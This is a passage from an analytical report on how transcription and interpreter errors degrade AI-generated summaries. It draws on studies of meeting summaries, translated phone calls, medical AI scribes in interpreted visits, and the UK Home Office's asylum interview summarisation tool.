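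The low score for verbs may not apply to testimony. The judge was rating the general quality of meeting summaries, and a changed verb such as "played" for "paid" might barely affect that rating. Small grammatical words, which would normally include "not", scored only 0.18, although a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer.

Accents may also cause a different pattern of errors from the one in this experiment, where a single synthetic voice read every speaker's lines and the errors came from noise and echo. Noise might garble a village's name once but leave it clear the next time, so the model can work out the right name. A speaker's accent may make the software misrecognise the name at every mention.

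Small models can also add names that do not belong. In *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) summarised French political debates after removing the speaker labels and adding simulated transcription errors. Mistral-7B, given step-by-step instructions, had a hallucination rate of 73.1% for people's names. The rate was 5.6% for a small DeepSeek model they had trained further on error-free debates. On five real debates, however, the DeepSeek model sometimes attributed quotes to people from its training examples.

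### Real meetings with many errors

Transcription errors have seemed to affect summaries of real meetings even less. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews two competitions for transcribing speech recorded at a distance, CHiME-7 and CHiME-8. One set of recordings came from office meetings of about six minutes with four to eight participants. The competing systems' error rates on these recordings ranged from about 11% to 70%, counting words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors.

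Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight summaries of each transcript, each about 200 words long. GPT-4o rated the summaries against the correct transcripts using the G-Eval method. Most of the differences between the systems were too small to be meaningful. Summaries based on transcripts with an error rate above 50% scored roughly as well as those based on the most accurate transcripts.

One explanation is that Gemini did recover from many of the errors. Participants in a meeting often repeat a point or respond to it, which gives a model several chances to understand it. Many errors are also harmless. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) tested whether models could tell whom a participant was addressing and who would speak next. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with Whisper's transcripts as with manual ones, even though Whisper's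 WER was 24%. Many of Whisper's errors were omitted fillers and minor hesitations.

The other explanation is that the ratings are too crude to detect the harm. Cornell and colleagues also deliberately damaged correct transcripts, and they report an appreciable fall in the ratings only when they deleted half of the words. They do not report one when they kept every word but assigned the speakers at random. If the ratings barely change when a transcript attributes remarks to the wrong speakers, they are a poor test of interview summaries, where it matters whether the official or the applicant mentioned a date.

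The error rate had a correlation of −0.54 with G-Eval's consistency rating, which measures whether the transcript supports the facts in the summary. The correlation was −0.34 for ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and −0.07 for the consistency score from UniEval, a smaller model trained to evaluate text. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only 29% of the variation in ratings (0.54²).

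The results also depended on the prompt, in which the researchers told Gemini to make clear who said what. In early trials without that instruction, the summaries were so generic that none of the ratings showed an appreciable link with transcription errors.

A summary can also be vague for reasons other than a faulty transcript. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system whose summaries blurred the differences between speakers who had discussed the same subject. Its developers changed the prompt to encourage more specific words.

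### Lost facts in translated phone calls

The best evidence that faulty transcripts lead to vaguer summaries comes from Sung and colleagues' study of telephone calls. GPT-4o summarised three English versions of each call: a human translation, a machine translation of the correct transcript, and a machine translation of an automatic transcript. The researchers used Whisper for transcription and NLLB for translation, after training both further on each language.

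To measure faithfulness, the smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, compared each fact in a summary with the human translation of the call, five lines at a time. A fact counted as supported if any five-line passage scored above 0.9.

To measure coverage, the researchers had GPT-4o list the 20 most important facts in the human translation. The lists varied between runs, so they repeated this five times and combined the results, which gave more weight to facts that appeared repeatedly. DeBERTa-v3 then checked whether each fact followed from any line of the summary. The method produces a list of missing and unsupported facts as well as the two scores, so a user can see what went wrong.

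| Language | WER | Coverage, human translation | Coverage, machine translation | Coverage, recognition and machine translation | Faithfulness, first and last versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.98 and 0.95 |
| Mandarin | 34% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.97 and 0.93 |
| Russian | 34% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.94 and 0.92 |
| Spanish | 23% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.94 and 0.92 |

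In the paper's detailed results, coverage fell by 40% for Arabic, 30% for Spanish, 27% for Russian and 13% for Mandarin. These falls are smaller than the paper's description of coverage as "nearly cut in half", but they are still large, especially as a 200-word summary of a ten-minute call already leaves out many facts. Faithfulness stayed above 0.9 in every language.

In all four languages, more than half of the loss in coverage occurred even when the machine translated a correct transcript, so better speech recognition alone would have prevented less than half of it. Word error rate was also a poor predictor of the loss. Mandarin and Russian had almost the same rate, but Russian lost about twice as large a share of its coverage.

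One Spanish call shows what happens to particular facts. Carlos had driven one of the speakers to visit a woman called Joana, and Ernesto was a member of the family:

| Version summarised | Coverage | Faithfulness | Carlos | Ernesto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.60 | 0.94 | "received no assistance during the visit" | Has bought a car and is learning to drive |
| Machine translation | 0.44 | 0.82 | "not receiving much attention" | Has bought a car and is taking driving lessons |
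| Recognition and machine translation | 0.20 | 0.84 | Showed a "lack of interest" | Is planning to buy a car |

According to the facts extracted from the human translation, nobody gave Carlos anything during the visit. The first summary changed this slightly, to Carlos receiving no assistance. By the last summary, others no longer neglected Carlos, and he instead took no interest in them.

Other details became vague or were left out, but not false. The first summary opened by mentioning health, family and home renovations, while the last referred only to "various personal and familial updates". The first also linked Carlos's postponed operation to one speaker's bad reaction to antibiotics, and then to the risks of self-medication. The last mentioned the operation without the link. Such omissions lower only the coverage score.

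The researchers conclude that GPT-4o tends to fall back on general statements when the transcript is faulty. These fit several readings of a garbled passage, so they are less likely to be wrong. The prompt's instruction to rely only on the conversation may have encouraged this.

GPT-4o wrote in general terms even when the text was correct, summarising a boy's baseball, karate and basketball as "various sports". Mistral-7B listed the activities but called the boy Ahmad instead of Ashraf. Of the four models compared on human translations, GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coverage but the lowest faithfulness. Users who choose a model for its detail may therefore also get more false information.

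### Why automatic scores show little damage

Older scoring methods mostly missed these losses. SummaC, which tests whether sentences in a source support those in a summary, was designed for written text. One version's score for the Spanish summaries rose from 0.76 with human translations to 0.79 when the input contained recognition and translation errors. FENICE checks the claims in a summary but not what the summary leaves out, so its score for the Spanish summaries fell only from 0.895 to 0.890.

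Sung and colleagues' own faithfulness score was not much better at distinguishing good input from bad. They compared summaries of human translations with summaries of the faulty versions, and assumed that the summary of the faulty version should score lower. They checked this with Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if every pair is in the expected order and 0 if as many pairs are in the wrong order as in the right one. The coefficient was 0.677 for coverage but only 0.153 for faithfulness. Ignoring ties, about 84% of pairs were in the expected order for coverage and 58% for faithfulness.

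Part of the problem is that DeBERTa-v3 accepts many unsupported statements, as its low score on labelled conversations showed. Most of the false statements it accepted had the wrong tense or the wrong person. One speaker remembered her mother getting in trouble if someone was sick, and the model accepted the statement that the mother "got in trouble for getting sick". Another speaker said an actor "plays on Murphy Brown", and the model accepted the statement that the speaker was in the show. A checker needs to catch these errors in testimony because they change who did something or whether it happened.

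The same summaries did worse on G-Eval, where the consistency rating fell from 0.88 to 0.62 for Arabic and from 0.90 to 0.74 for Spanish. Language models have biases as judges, including a preference for fluent text, but these would normally make their ratings too high. The finding that faithfulness stayed above 90% is therefore probably too high as well.

The researchers also asked 12 people to rank summaries by accuracy and informativeness. Coverage correlated fairly well with the informativeness rankings (0.475), but faithfulness correlated less well with the accuracy rankings (0.259). The participants agreed with one another on only 60% of pairs, and they found it exhausting to check a summary against a long conversation. A caseworker with a full interview transcript would face the same difficulty.

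Newer models are better at detecting some kinds of error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested models as judges of dialogue summaries. GPT-5 was good at detecting missing turns and distorted viewpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well with misattributed remarks and out-of-order turns, but moderately to poorly on several other errors. A judge that saw only the faulty transcript of the Spanish call would still have no basis for rejecting the claim that Carlos wasn't interested.

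### People summarising the same recordings

People seem to lose detail in a similar way. In *Speech vs. Transcript* (Sharma, Shon and colleagues, 2024), professional annotators summarised 1,002 two-minute extracts from radio interviews. Some listened to the recording and others read a correct transcript. For 100 of the extracts, annotators also worked from Whisper transcripts, all of which contained errors.

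Summaries of the Whisper transcripts averaged 74 words, compared with 85 for summaries of the correct transcripts. They also matched the source less closely on names and other entities, scoring 30.2 compared with 35.2. The two sets scored almost the same on factual consistency, at 83.5 and 83.6. GPT-4o's summaries of phone calls similarly lost detail but stayed about as faithful.

However, the consistency scores came from UniEval, whose scores were almost unrelated to transcription errors in the meeting experiment. The researchers also excluded recordings with a WER above 25%, so the study cannot show how people cope with very poor transcripts.

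The evidence that listeners wrote more factually consistent summaries than readers is mixed. The listeners' summaries scored 84.6 on UniEval and the readers' scored 82.7. But in a test with 15 human judges and 30 recordings, the judges found the reader's summary more factual in 40% of comparisons and the listener's in 23%. The readers could have benefited both from the judges having the transcript rather than the audio and from writing longer summaries (79 words, compared with 57).

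For testimony, a person who can read the transcript and replay doubtful passages would probably do better than either group, though the experiment did not test this.

### Warnings, clean-up and direct audio

An obvious remedy is to warn the model that the transcript may contain errors. Jung and Choi tried this with 1,500 Korean questions about written passages. They turned the questions into synthetic speech, added noise at seven levels and transcribed the result with Whisper. They then gave four language models each transcribed question with the correct text of its passage. In the warning, they told the models that the question might contain errors and asked them to infer the intended question.

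The warning did not reliably help. Averaged over the noisy recordings, it lowered SOLAR's answer score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer matches the right one, from 0.606 to 0.569. A small version of Qwen2.5 also got slightly worse, and the scores of the two largest models changed by less than 0.006 in either direction. The experiment tested only whether a warning leads to better guesses, so asking a model to point out doubtful words might still be useful.

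A single wrong character often caused problems. Korean writes each syllable as one character, and many Korean words of Chinese origin are built from one-syllable parts, so one mistake can produce a different word. In one case, a question about the Qing dynasty became a question about the "first dynasty". The smaller Qwen model scored 0.647 on the 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, compared with 0.819 on the full set of correct questions. The two sets contain different mixes of questions, so the difference is only a rough measure of the harm.

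Correcting a transcript with a language model before summarising it can make the summary worse. Binici, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MEDSAGE* with recordings of 57 acted doctor-patient consultations. They had Llama-3-8B correct the automatic transcripts, which three models then summarised as medical notes. The correction lowered the notes' scores for medical terms by between 11% and 23%. The researchers suggest that Llama-3-8B was too small and may have added irrelevant medical terms. They cite earlier work in which this kind of correction succeeded only with much larger models.

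Some of the transcripts needed little correction. Llama's notes scored 21.4 out of 100 for medical terms when based on transcripts from the large version of Whisper, which had a WER of 25%, compared with 22.1 for notes based on human transcripts. Binici and colleagues had more success when they trained the summarising models on conversations with realistic errors, which raised the score on automatic transcripts by up to 16%.

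Jung and Choi also compared Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts audio, with a cascade of Whisper and a closely matched text version of Qwen. In the heaviest noise, the audio model scored 0.630 and the cascade 0.518. But the audio model also scored 0.850 on clean recordings, higher than the text model's 0.819 with perfectly correct questions, so some of its advantage must come from something other than avoiding transcription errors. The heaviest noise still reduced the audio model's score by less relative to clean audio, 26% compared with 36% for the cascade.

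Whether it helps to give a model audio directly depends heavily on the model. *AHELM* (2025) compared how accurately systems transcribed noisy speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which takes audio directly, came first with a word error rate of 3.9%. Three of the other systems in the top five combined a separate recogniser with GPT-4o. An early preview of GPT-4o Audio, which also takes audio directly, came last with an error rate of 82%.

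### Whether stronger models restore what was lost

A stronger model can recover the right word if the rest of the transcript contains evidence for it. If the man in the first example goes on to say that his uncle sold a car to raise the money, a good model can infer that "played" should be "paid". If he says nothing more about the payment, even the best model can only choose the more likely reading.

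Information theory expresses this as a limit. If a summary depends on the speech only through the transcript, then:

Information about the speech in the summary ≤ information about the speech in the transcript

A better model can get closer to the limit but cannot exceed it. General knowledge helps it choose between possible readings, but only by drawing on what people usually say, which may not be what this speaker said.

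Guesses based on what people usually say are right most of the time, so a high average accuracy could hide errors in the most unusual accounts. Suppose "my uncle played the guard" appears in 100 interview transcripts, and 95 of the speakers actually said "paid". A model that always writes "paid" will be right 95% of the time, but it will change the story of all five people whose uncles really posed as guards.

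Jung and Choi's results suggest that a larger model handles faulty transcripts only slightly better. In the heaviest noise, the larger version of Qwen2.5 kept 68% of the score it got with correct questions, and the smaller one kept 63%. All four models kept between 63% and 71%, although their scores with correct questions differed widely. The researchers concluded that the main limit was the information lost in transcription, not the ability of the language model.

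The models in that test had two advantages over a summariser. They could compare a garbled question with a correct passage, and they needed only one answer. But they were also far smaller than many commercial models, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Gemini's results on office meetings suggest that a more capable model can correct many transcript errors, but the ratings were too coarse to show which facts Gemini had restored.

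Even the studies from 2026 often used older models. Sung and colleagues published in November 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. *DIAL-SUMMER* used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge summaries, not to write them. The leading models of late 2026 probably use context to correct more errors than GPT-4o did, but their wrong guesses may be harder to spot.

To test whether a model corrects errors from context or guesses, researchers could plant errors in interview transcripts, including some that later sentences resolve and others that nothing in the transcript resolves. A model that relies on context should correct the resolvable errors and leave the others open. If it "corrects" both with equal confidence, it is guessing at the errors that the transcript can't resolve.

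## Interpreter errors in AI-written medical notes

In an experiment with deliberate interpreter errors, two commercial AI scribes carried more than half of the errors into the medical note. A recording of an interpreted visit can contain both the patient's own words and the interpreter's version. A summarising model with access to both could use the patient's words to identify what the interpreter left out.

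### How a scribe handles two languages

The clinician records the conversation, usually on a phone or computer, and the scribe transcribes it, labels each turn with a speaker and drafts a note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, which separates what the patient reports from the examination findings, the clinician's assessment and the plan. If the scribe assigns a patient's words to the clinician, the note can therefore present a complaint as a finding. The clinician is supposed to check the draft before it enters the patient's record, where other staff rely on it for prescriptions and later decisions.

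Microsoft's *Capture Spanish (U.S. market)* (2025) tells clinicians to leave its scribe's Spanish setting off if an interpreter is present. The transcript then mixes English with phonetic spellings of the Spanish, so the note probably depends almost entirely on the interpreter's English. Microsoft's *Record multilingual conversations* describes a newer multilingual setting, but its transcripts are one continuous block of text with no speaker labels. If a patient says "itching" and the interpreter says "burning", a model working from this text might report two symptoms.

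Abridge, a competitor, includes every language by default. According to its *Record an Encounter in Multiple Languages*, the software detects which of 28 languages each person is speaking, including interpreters, and writes the note in English. *Record an Encounter With Multiple People in the Room* says that everything spoken contributes to the note, which is not organized by speaker. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a symptom came from the patient or the interpreter. Clinicians can replay the audio to check a doubtful passage. Metro South Health, a public health service in Queensland, Australia, allows clinicians to use its English-language scribe with an interpreter, but tells patients that it does not record their voices.

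### Twenty planted errors

For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts for five medical visits in Spanish and English. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, played the patient, the clinician and the interpreter. The scripts contained 20 deliberate interpreter errors, modelled on errors found in earlier studies of real visits. Half changed what the patient or a child's caregiver said in Spanish, and the other half what the clinician said in English.

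In August 2025 the researchers played the recordings to two unnamed AI scribes. Product A explicitly supported Spanish, and product B used GPT-4o. Two investigators independently judged whether each error had reached the note and agreed in 39 of 40 cases.

| Planted errors | Number | Passed on by product A | Passed on by product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 |
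| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| In the patient's speech | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| In the clinician's speech | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The scribes' apparent success with additions probably had more to do with who was speaking than with the type of error. Product B repeated every error in the patient's speech but only one of the four additions, so the other three must have been in the clinician's speech, where both products did well.

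The overall rates also depend on the errors being split evenly between speakers. If 80% of an interpreter's errors affected the patient's speech, the same products would pass on about 70% and 84% of them.

Some of the scoring was debatable. In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well, and product A wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another, the interpreter left black stools out of the clinician's question, and both products wrote that the patient had denied having them. The researchers counted these false denials as interpreter errors that the scribe had passed on, but they could also be counted as fabrications by the scribe.

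The researchers therefore recalculated the results without them. Product A's total fell from 11 to 9 and product B's from 12 to 11. The counts for omissions became 4 out of 9 for product A and 6 out of 9 for product B. The difference between speakers remained. Product A's count was 7 out of 10 for the patient's speech and 2 out of 10 for the clinician's, while product B's counts were 10 and 1 out of 10.

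### What happened to particular statements

These are some of the examples in the paper, slightly shortened:

| Original statement | Interpreter's version | Product A's note | Product B's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: three months ago | More than three months ago | Over three months | More than three months |
| Caregiver: he coughs at night and wheezes when he breathes | He coughs at night | Cough and night-time wheezing | Night-time cough |
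| Caregiver: he has a yellow crust that he keeps scratching | It is very itchy | Severe itching and yellow crusting | Very itchy rash |
| Caregiver: his throat itches | His throat is burning | Burning throat | Burning throat |
| Patient: I don't hear that well, and my right ear rings | My right ear rings | Ringing, "no other hearing problems" | Ringing |
| Clinician: two extra-strength Tylenol every 6 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 6 hours | Every 6 hours |
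| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? | Denies both | Denies both |

The change to "more than three months" is small but can matter for some symptoms. For example, doctors commonly define chronic pain as pain that lasts longer than three months.

Product A included the wheezing and the yellow crust, which appeared only in the Spanish. A model might guess wheezing from a night-time cough, but a yellow crust is harder to guess, so the product probably used the Spanish. It seems to have merged the two descriptions of the rash, taking the crust from the caregiver and the severe itching from the interpreter. It also introduced a small error of its own by placing the wheezing at night.

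Product A passed on all the interpreter's errors in rendering the patient's speech except these two, which were both omissions. Where the interpreter replaced one symptom with another, the note contained the interpreter's version. Merging two versions can restore a missing detail, but if the versions conflict, the model has to use one or report both.

The hearing example is worse than an ordinary omission because "no other hearing problems" suggests that someone has already asked about hearing loss. A doctor who read only about ringing in one ear could still ask about it.

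In the Tylenol example, both notes matched what the clinician said, and the researchers counted them as successes. But the patient heard "every 4 hours". Extra-strength tablets contain 500 mg of paracetamol each, so two every four hours would be 6 g a day, well above the usual adult maximum of 4 g. Nothing in the quoted notes would alert the doctor to this. If the patient later suffered liver damage, it would appear from the record that they had ignored correct advice.

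The same problem arose when the clinician said not to use a steroid cream for more than 10 days and the interpreter left out the limit. Product B's note included the limit, although the patient had never heard it.

Some of these errors have little to do with AI. A doctor who asked in English about black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the stomach, and heard "no" would probably have written the same false denial. Such a doctor would also have written "burning throat" and "more than three months". The scribes mostly failed to use information that an English-speaking doctor does not have, but the study did not compare them with doctors writing their own notes, so the results do not show that scribes make interpreted visits less safe.

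### A preference for English, or for certain speakers

A scribe that ignored the Spanish would pass on all ten errors in the patient's speech but very few in the clinician's, because it would have the clinician's original words. Product B almost exactly matched this pattern, passing on all ten of the patient's and two of the clinician's. In an earlier version of their abstract, Rabotin and colleagues suggested a possible bias towards English speech, but they dropped this from the published version. They point out that such a bias cannot explain how product A recovered the wheezing and the crust.

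The results also suggest that the models may give more weight to the clinician's words than to the interpreter's, and more to the interpreter's than to the patient's. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a preference for English, because the clinician always spoke English and the patient always spoke Spanish. Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating the visits with a Spanish-speaking clinician and an English-speaking patient.

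Microsoft's *DAX Copilot FAQs* (2024) offers a little evidence against deliberate ranking of speakers. It describes the company's scribe as giving equal treatment to everyone who contributes to a patient's history, such as the parents of a sick child. But the scribes in the experiment were anonymous, and a language model could favour some speakers without its developers intending it.

The researchers scored only the finished notes, so the study also cannot show where the Spanish was lost. Product B's note may lack the wheezing because the speech recogniser failed to transcribe the Spanish, because the language model received the Spanish but used the interpreter's version instead, or because the model left the wheezing out as it would any other detail. The transcripts would show whether recognition had failed. Running the same visits without interpreter errors would show which details the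 scribes drop anyway, but the main article reports no such test.

Developers need a better Spanish recogniser if recognition fails, but if the model discards a correct Spanish transcript, changing its instructions may help.

The experiment was also small. Even if the planted errors were a random sample of real ones, 12 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 81%. The visits were scripted, the language pair was Spanish and English, and the scribes processed played-back audio rather than a live conversation. The two researchers who wrote the scripts also analyzed the results. Companies update their products often, so current scribes may do better.

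A scribe that relied more on the patient's words would carry a risk the experiment did not measure. If the software misrecognised the Spanish, the scribe could replace the interpreter's correct translation with a wrong statement. A fair test of recovery therefore needs many correct interpretations as well as faulty ones.

### Scribes in bilingual and multilingual clinics

AI scribes can write good English notes from other languages when no interpreter is involved. Doctors in Riyadh usually speak Arabic with their patients but write their notes in English. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, Khan et al., 2026) tested a scribe called Sahl AI on 55 real visits there. Physicians who had listened to the full recordings rated the accuracy of the unedited notes at an average of 4.53 out of 5 for visits mainly in Arabic and 4.77 for those mainly in English.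 The difference was not statistically significant, but only 15 visits were mainly in English.

The ratings for translation into English averaged 4.85, which suggests that a scribe could work directly from the patient's words in interpreted visits. However, some of the authors are affiliated with the scribe's maker.

Switching between languages can also cause transcription errors. *Ambient AI Documentation in Mixed-Language Encounters* (2026) tested an AI scribe on 24 re-enacted visits in which people mixed English with Spanish or Mandarin. The median transcription error was 4% for Spanish and 9% for Mandarin, with some results as high as 67%. In the Mandarin visits, the software often deleted words where the language changed. Such deletions could do more harm in interpreted visits, where the language changes at almost every turn. The low Spanish figure also shows that poor recognition of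 Spanish is not inevitable, although Rabotin and colleagues may have tested different products.

Dialect may also lower the quality of notes. In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*, Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026) played ten scripted visits to three AI scribes. Clinicians rated the notes 3.77 out of 5 when the patient spoke Gronings, a dialect of the northern Netherlands, and 3.98 for the standard Dutch visits. Overall, the notes scored lower for completeness (3.81) than for correctness (4.21).

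Other evaluations did not measure accuracy. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 78 observed visits in Singapore with a scribe that handles five languages. Doctors spent 15% less time on documentation and more time looking at the patient. But 63 of the visits were in English, and the system stored no audio to compare with the notes.

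In India, relatives often speak for the patient, and people may mix several languages in one visit. Jaiswal and colleagues found no large public collection of real Indian consultations for testing AI scribes. The four companies they interviewed each used their own data and measures, so hospitals cannot easily compare their products.

Evidence from real interpreted visits is even scarcer. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of scribes in everyday use, none of which reported results by patients' language. Ekstrom also found evidence on interpreter-assisted visits "notably absent" from the wider literature. The physicians surveyed in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) did name scribes' limited function with non-English-speaking patients as a barrier to using them.

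There is also anecdotal evidence, such as a quote on an Abridge promotional page from Eric Lee, a doctor at the Californian health provider AltaMed who co-wrote the planted-error study. Lee had seen a Mandarin-speaking stroke patient through an interpreter and called the resulting note "a perfect hospital summary". But a doctor who needs an interpreter can only judge whether the note matches the English half of the conversation.

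### What a doctor's review can catch

Doctors are good at noticing absurd errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes Dutch drafts in which the stomach medicine pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient was having no fun.

Clinicians also notice statements in AI drafts that conflict with what they remember. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used Abridge. The clinicians corrected drug names, removed unjustified certainty and restored omitted statements that the patient had denied certain symptoms. Some reported that when relatives or interpreters were present, the draft could attribute words to the wrong person. In one case, the draft included a spouse's transplant in the patient's history.

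*For the record* (2026), a review of research on these tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes generated by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction should not be assumed for interpreter errors, because the doctor knows only the interpreter's version of what the patient said. A doctor can correct a misrecognised drug name from memory, but remembers the interpreter's "burning throat" as the patient's words and never heard any detail the interpreter left out.

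A doctor reviewing the note could even delete a correct detail. If product A's note mentions wheezing but the doctor heard only about a cough from the interpreter, the doctor may think the AI invented the wheezing and remove it. One clinician in Guo and colleagues' study complained that a draft sometimes "says something I don't even know where it took it from". An AI scribe that recovers a detail from the patient's own words therefore needs to show the doctor where it came from.

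Doctors may also trust a fluent draft too readily. Ekstrom cites a study of prescribing software in which clinicians abandoned a correct initial judgement in about 5% of cases after receiving wrong advice. Nobody has established whether the same happens with draft notes, which contain many statements rather than a single recommendation.

A bilingual colleague could check the note against the audio, if the clinic keeps it. An easier check is possible before the patient leaves. Some of the clinicians in California already summarise the visit aloud at the end to help the scribe. If an interpreter translated that summary, the patient could correct "more than three months" or mention the hearing trouble again. Asking the patient to repeat the instructions might also reveal the "every 4 hours" error. Like a read-back, this works less well if the same interpreter translates.

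## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Since April 2026, caseworkers who decide asylum claims in the UK have had an AI tool that summarises interview transcripts. Specialists rejected 9% of its summaries in a 2024 pilot and 22% of a sample after the rollout, but they applied different rules each time. Neither figure is likely to include interpreters' mistakes, which are already in the transcript when the tool receives it. Claimants can correct the transcript but do not see the summary.

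### What the tool reads and writes

The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews is called Asylum Case Summarisation. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

The tool summarises the transcript that a caseworker typed during the interview, normally from the interpreter's English and sometimes with long answers condensed. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the summary helps a caseworker get to know a case or return to it after a break. In the pilot, the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The Home Office says the designers left references out to keep the tool technically simple.

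The transcripts have other weaknesses. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the UK's borders inspector, examined casework from the second half of 2025. His inspectors found caseworkers who asked applicants to limit their answers, explored important facts inadequately and recorded relevant facts poorly. A summary cannot include what applicants were stopped from saying. Most interviews were supposed to last two hours, although the Home Office replied that it had allowed up to three since November 2024. In the year to October 2025, 64% of sampled interviews were satisfactory, against a target of 75%.

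### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office ran the pilot in two of its decision-making units, in two eight-week phases. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both phases, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The ministry did not publish the number of summaries, but 9% of about 334 would be roughly 30.

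Caseworkers who used the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. The caseworkers logged their own times, and the figure excludes the time specialists spent checking the summaries.

The ministry also found that the tool did not change the quality of decisions. However, specialists had removed the worst summaries, so the pilot could not show what happens when caseworkers also receive those summaries, as they do in everyday use.

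The measure of decision quality was also weak. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. Tuckett's inspectors later used Calibre data to calculate the share of decisions that were satisfactory over a year and got 54%, while the Home Office got 62% for the same period. Nobody could reconcile the two figures. Because the measure was so uncertain, a small sample could easily miss a modest fall in quality.

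Very few caseworkers gave their views on the tool. After the first phase, 26 answered a survey, a response rate of 43%. Of these, 77% said that the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% said they would keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Only six caseworkers answered after the second phase (13%), and the Home Office excluded their answers.

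According to the evaluation, 23% of users were also not fully confident in the summaries. It does not give the number of respondents, but six out of 26 is 23%, so the figure probably comes from the same survey. It measures users' opinions and is not a second error rate.

The Home Office also interviewed 11 users after the second phase, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who missed a fact that the summary omitted would not know that the summary had influenced them.

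The published results do not break down the errors by language or by whether the claimant used an interpreter, so the error rate for speakers of a particular language could be much higher than the overall 9%. The ministry compared the outcomes of claims for the most common nationality and found no significant difference between the two groups, but it had too few cases to test the effect on every group of claimants.

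Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that summaries are likely to contain more mistakes when the interviewee's first language is not English, because much of the model's training data comes from English-language and Western sources. This is plausible, but the tool reads the English of the interpreter and the caseworker, so it does not have to understand Tigrinya or Pashto. It is more likely to have trouble with unfamiliar place names, family relationships and political groups, or with an interpreter's unusual English.

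### Checks after the rollout

The Home Office originally planned to introduce the tool in January 2026. On 20 April, Norris told Parliament that it was not yet in operational use. Open Rights Group says the Home Office rolled it out to all asylum caseworkers that month. If both are right, the rollout began in the last ten days of April.

By the end of July, the Home Office's subject matter experts had checked 203 summaries. A summary that fails or that a reviewer flags goes to a second review. The Home Office disclosed the results of the checks in response to a freedom of information request. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the Electronic Immigration Network, an immigration law information service, and *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) both describe these results.

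| Result | Summaries | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first review | 139 | 68% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% |
| No result given | 19 | 9% |
| Went to a second review | 56 | 28% |
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% |

Illingworth stresses that more than half of the summaries in the second review failed again. But if all 56 came from the original 203, the second reviewers cleared 26 that somebody had failed or flagged, and the final failure rate would be 15% rather than 22%. That many reversals would also mean that specialists often disagree about whether a summary is good enough, or that the first reviewers flag anything doubtful.

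Expert reviewers score each summary on five criteria, but only two can make it fail. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's rule that a summary fails if the reviewer considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for consistency (factual accuracy). A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview, does not make it fail.

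Suppose a woman describes her arrest, her release and a later threat against her sister, and the summary leaves out the threat. Everything in the summary is correct, so it scores well for consistency. If the reviewer also finds that it gives a reasonable first idea of the case, it passes, even though the threat may be why she fears going back. It would fail only if the reviewer thought the omission made the whole summary useless for orientation.

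This rule is strict about false statements but lenient about omissions, which were GPT-4o's main weakness in the phone-call summaries that Sung and colleagues studied. Because it passes incomplete summaries, it is poorly suited to finding out whether the Home Office's tool has the same weakness.

### Why 9% and 22% are not comparable

Open Rights Group describes both the 22% and the 15% as "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%, but acknowledges that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear. These figures cannot establish that the tool performed worse after the rollout, though it may well have.

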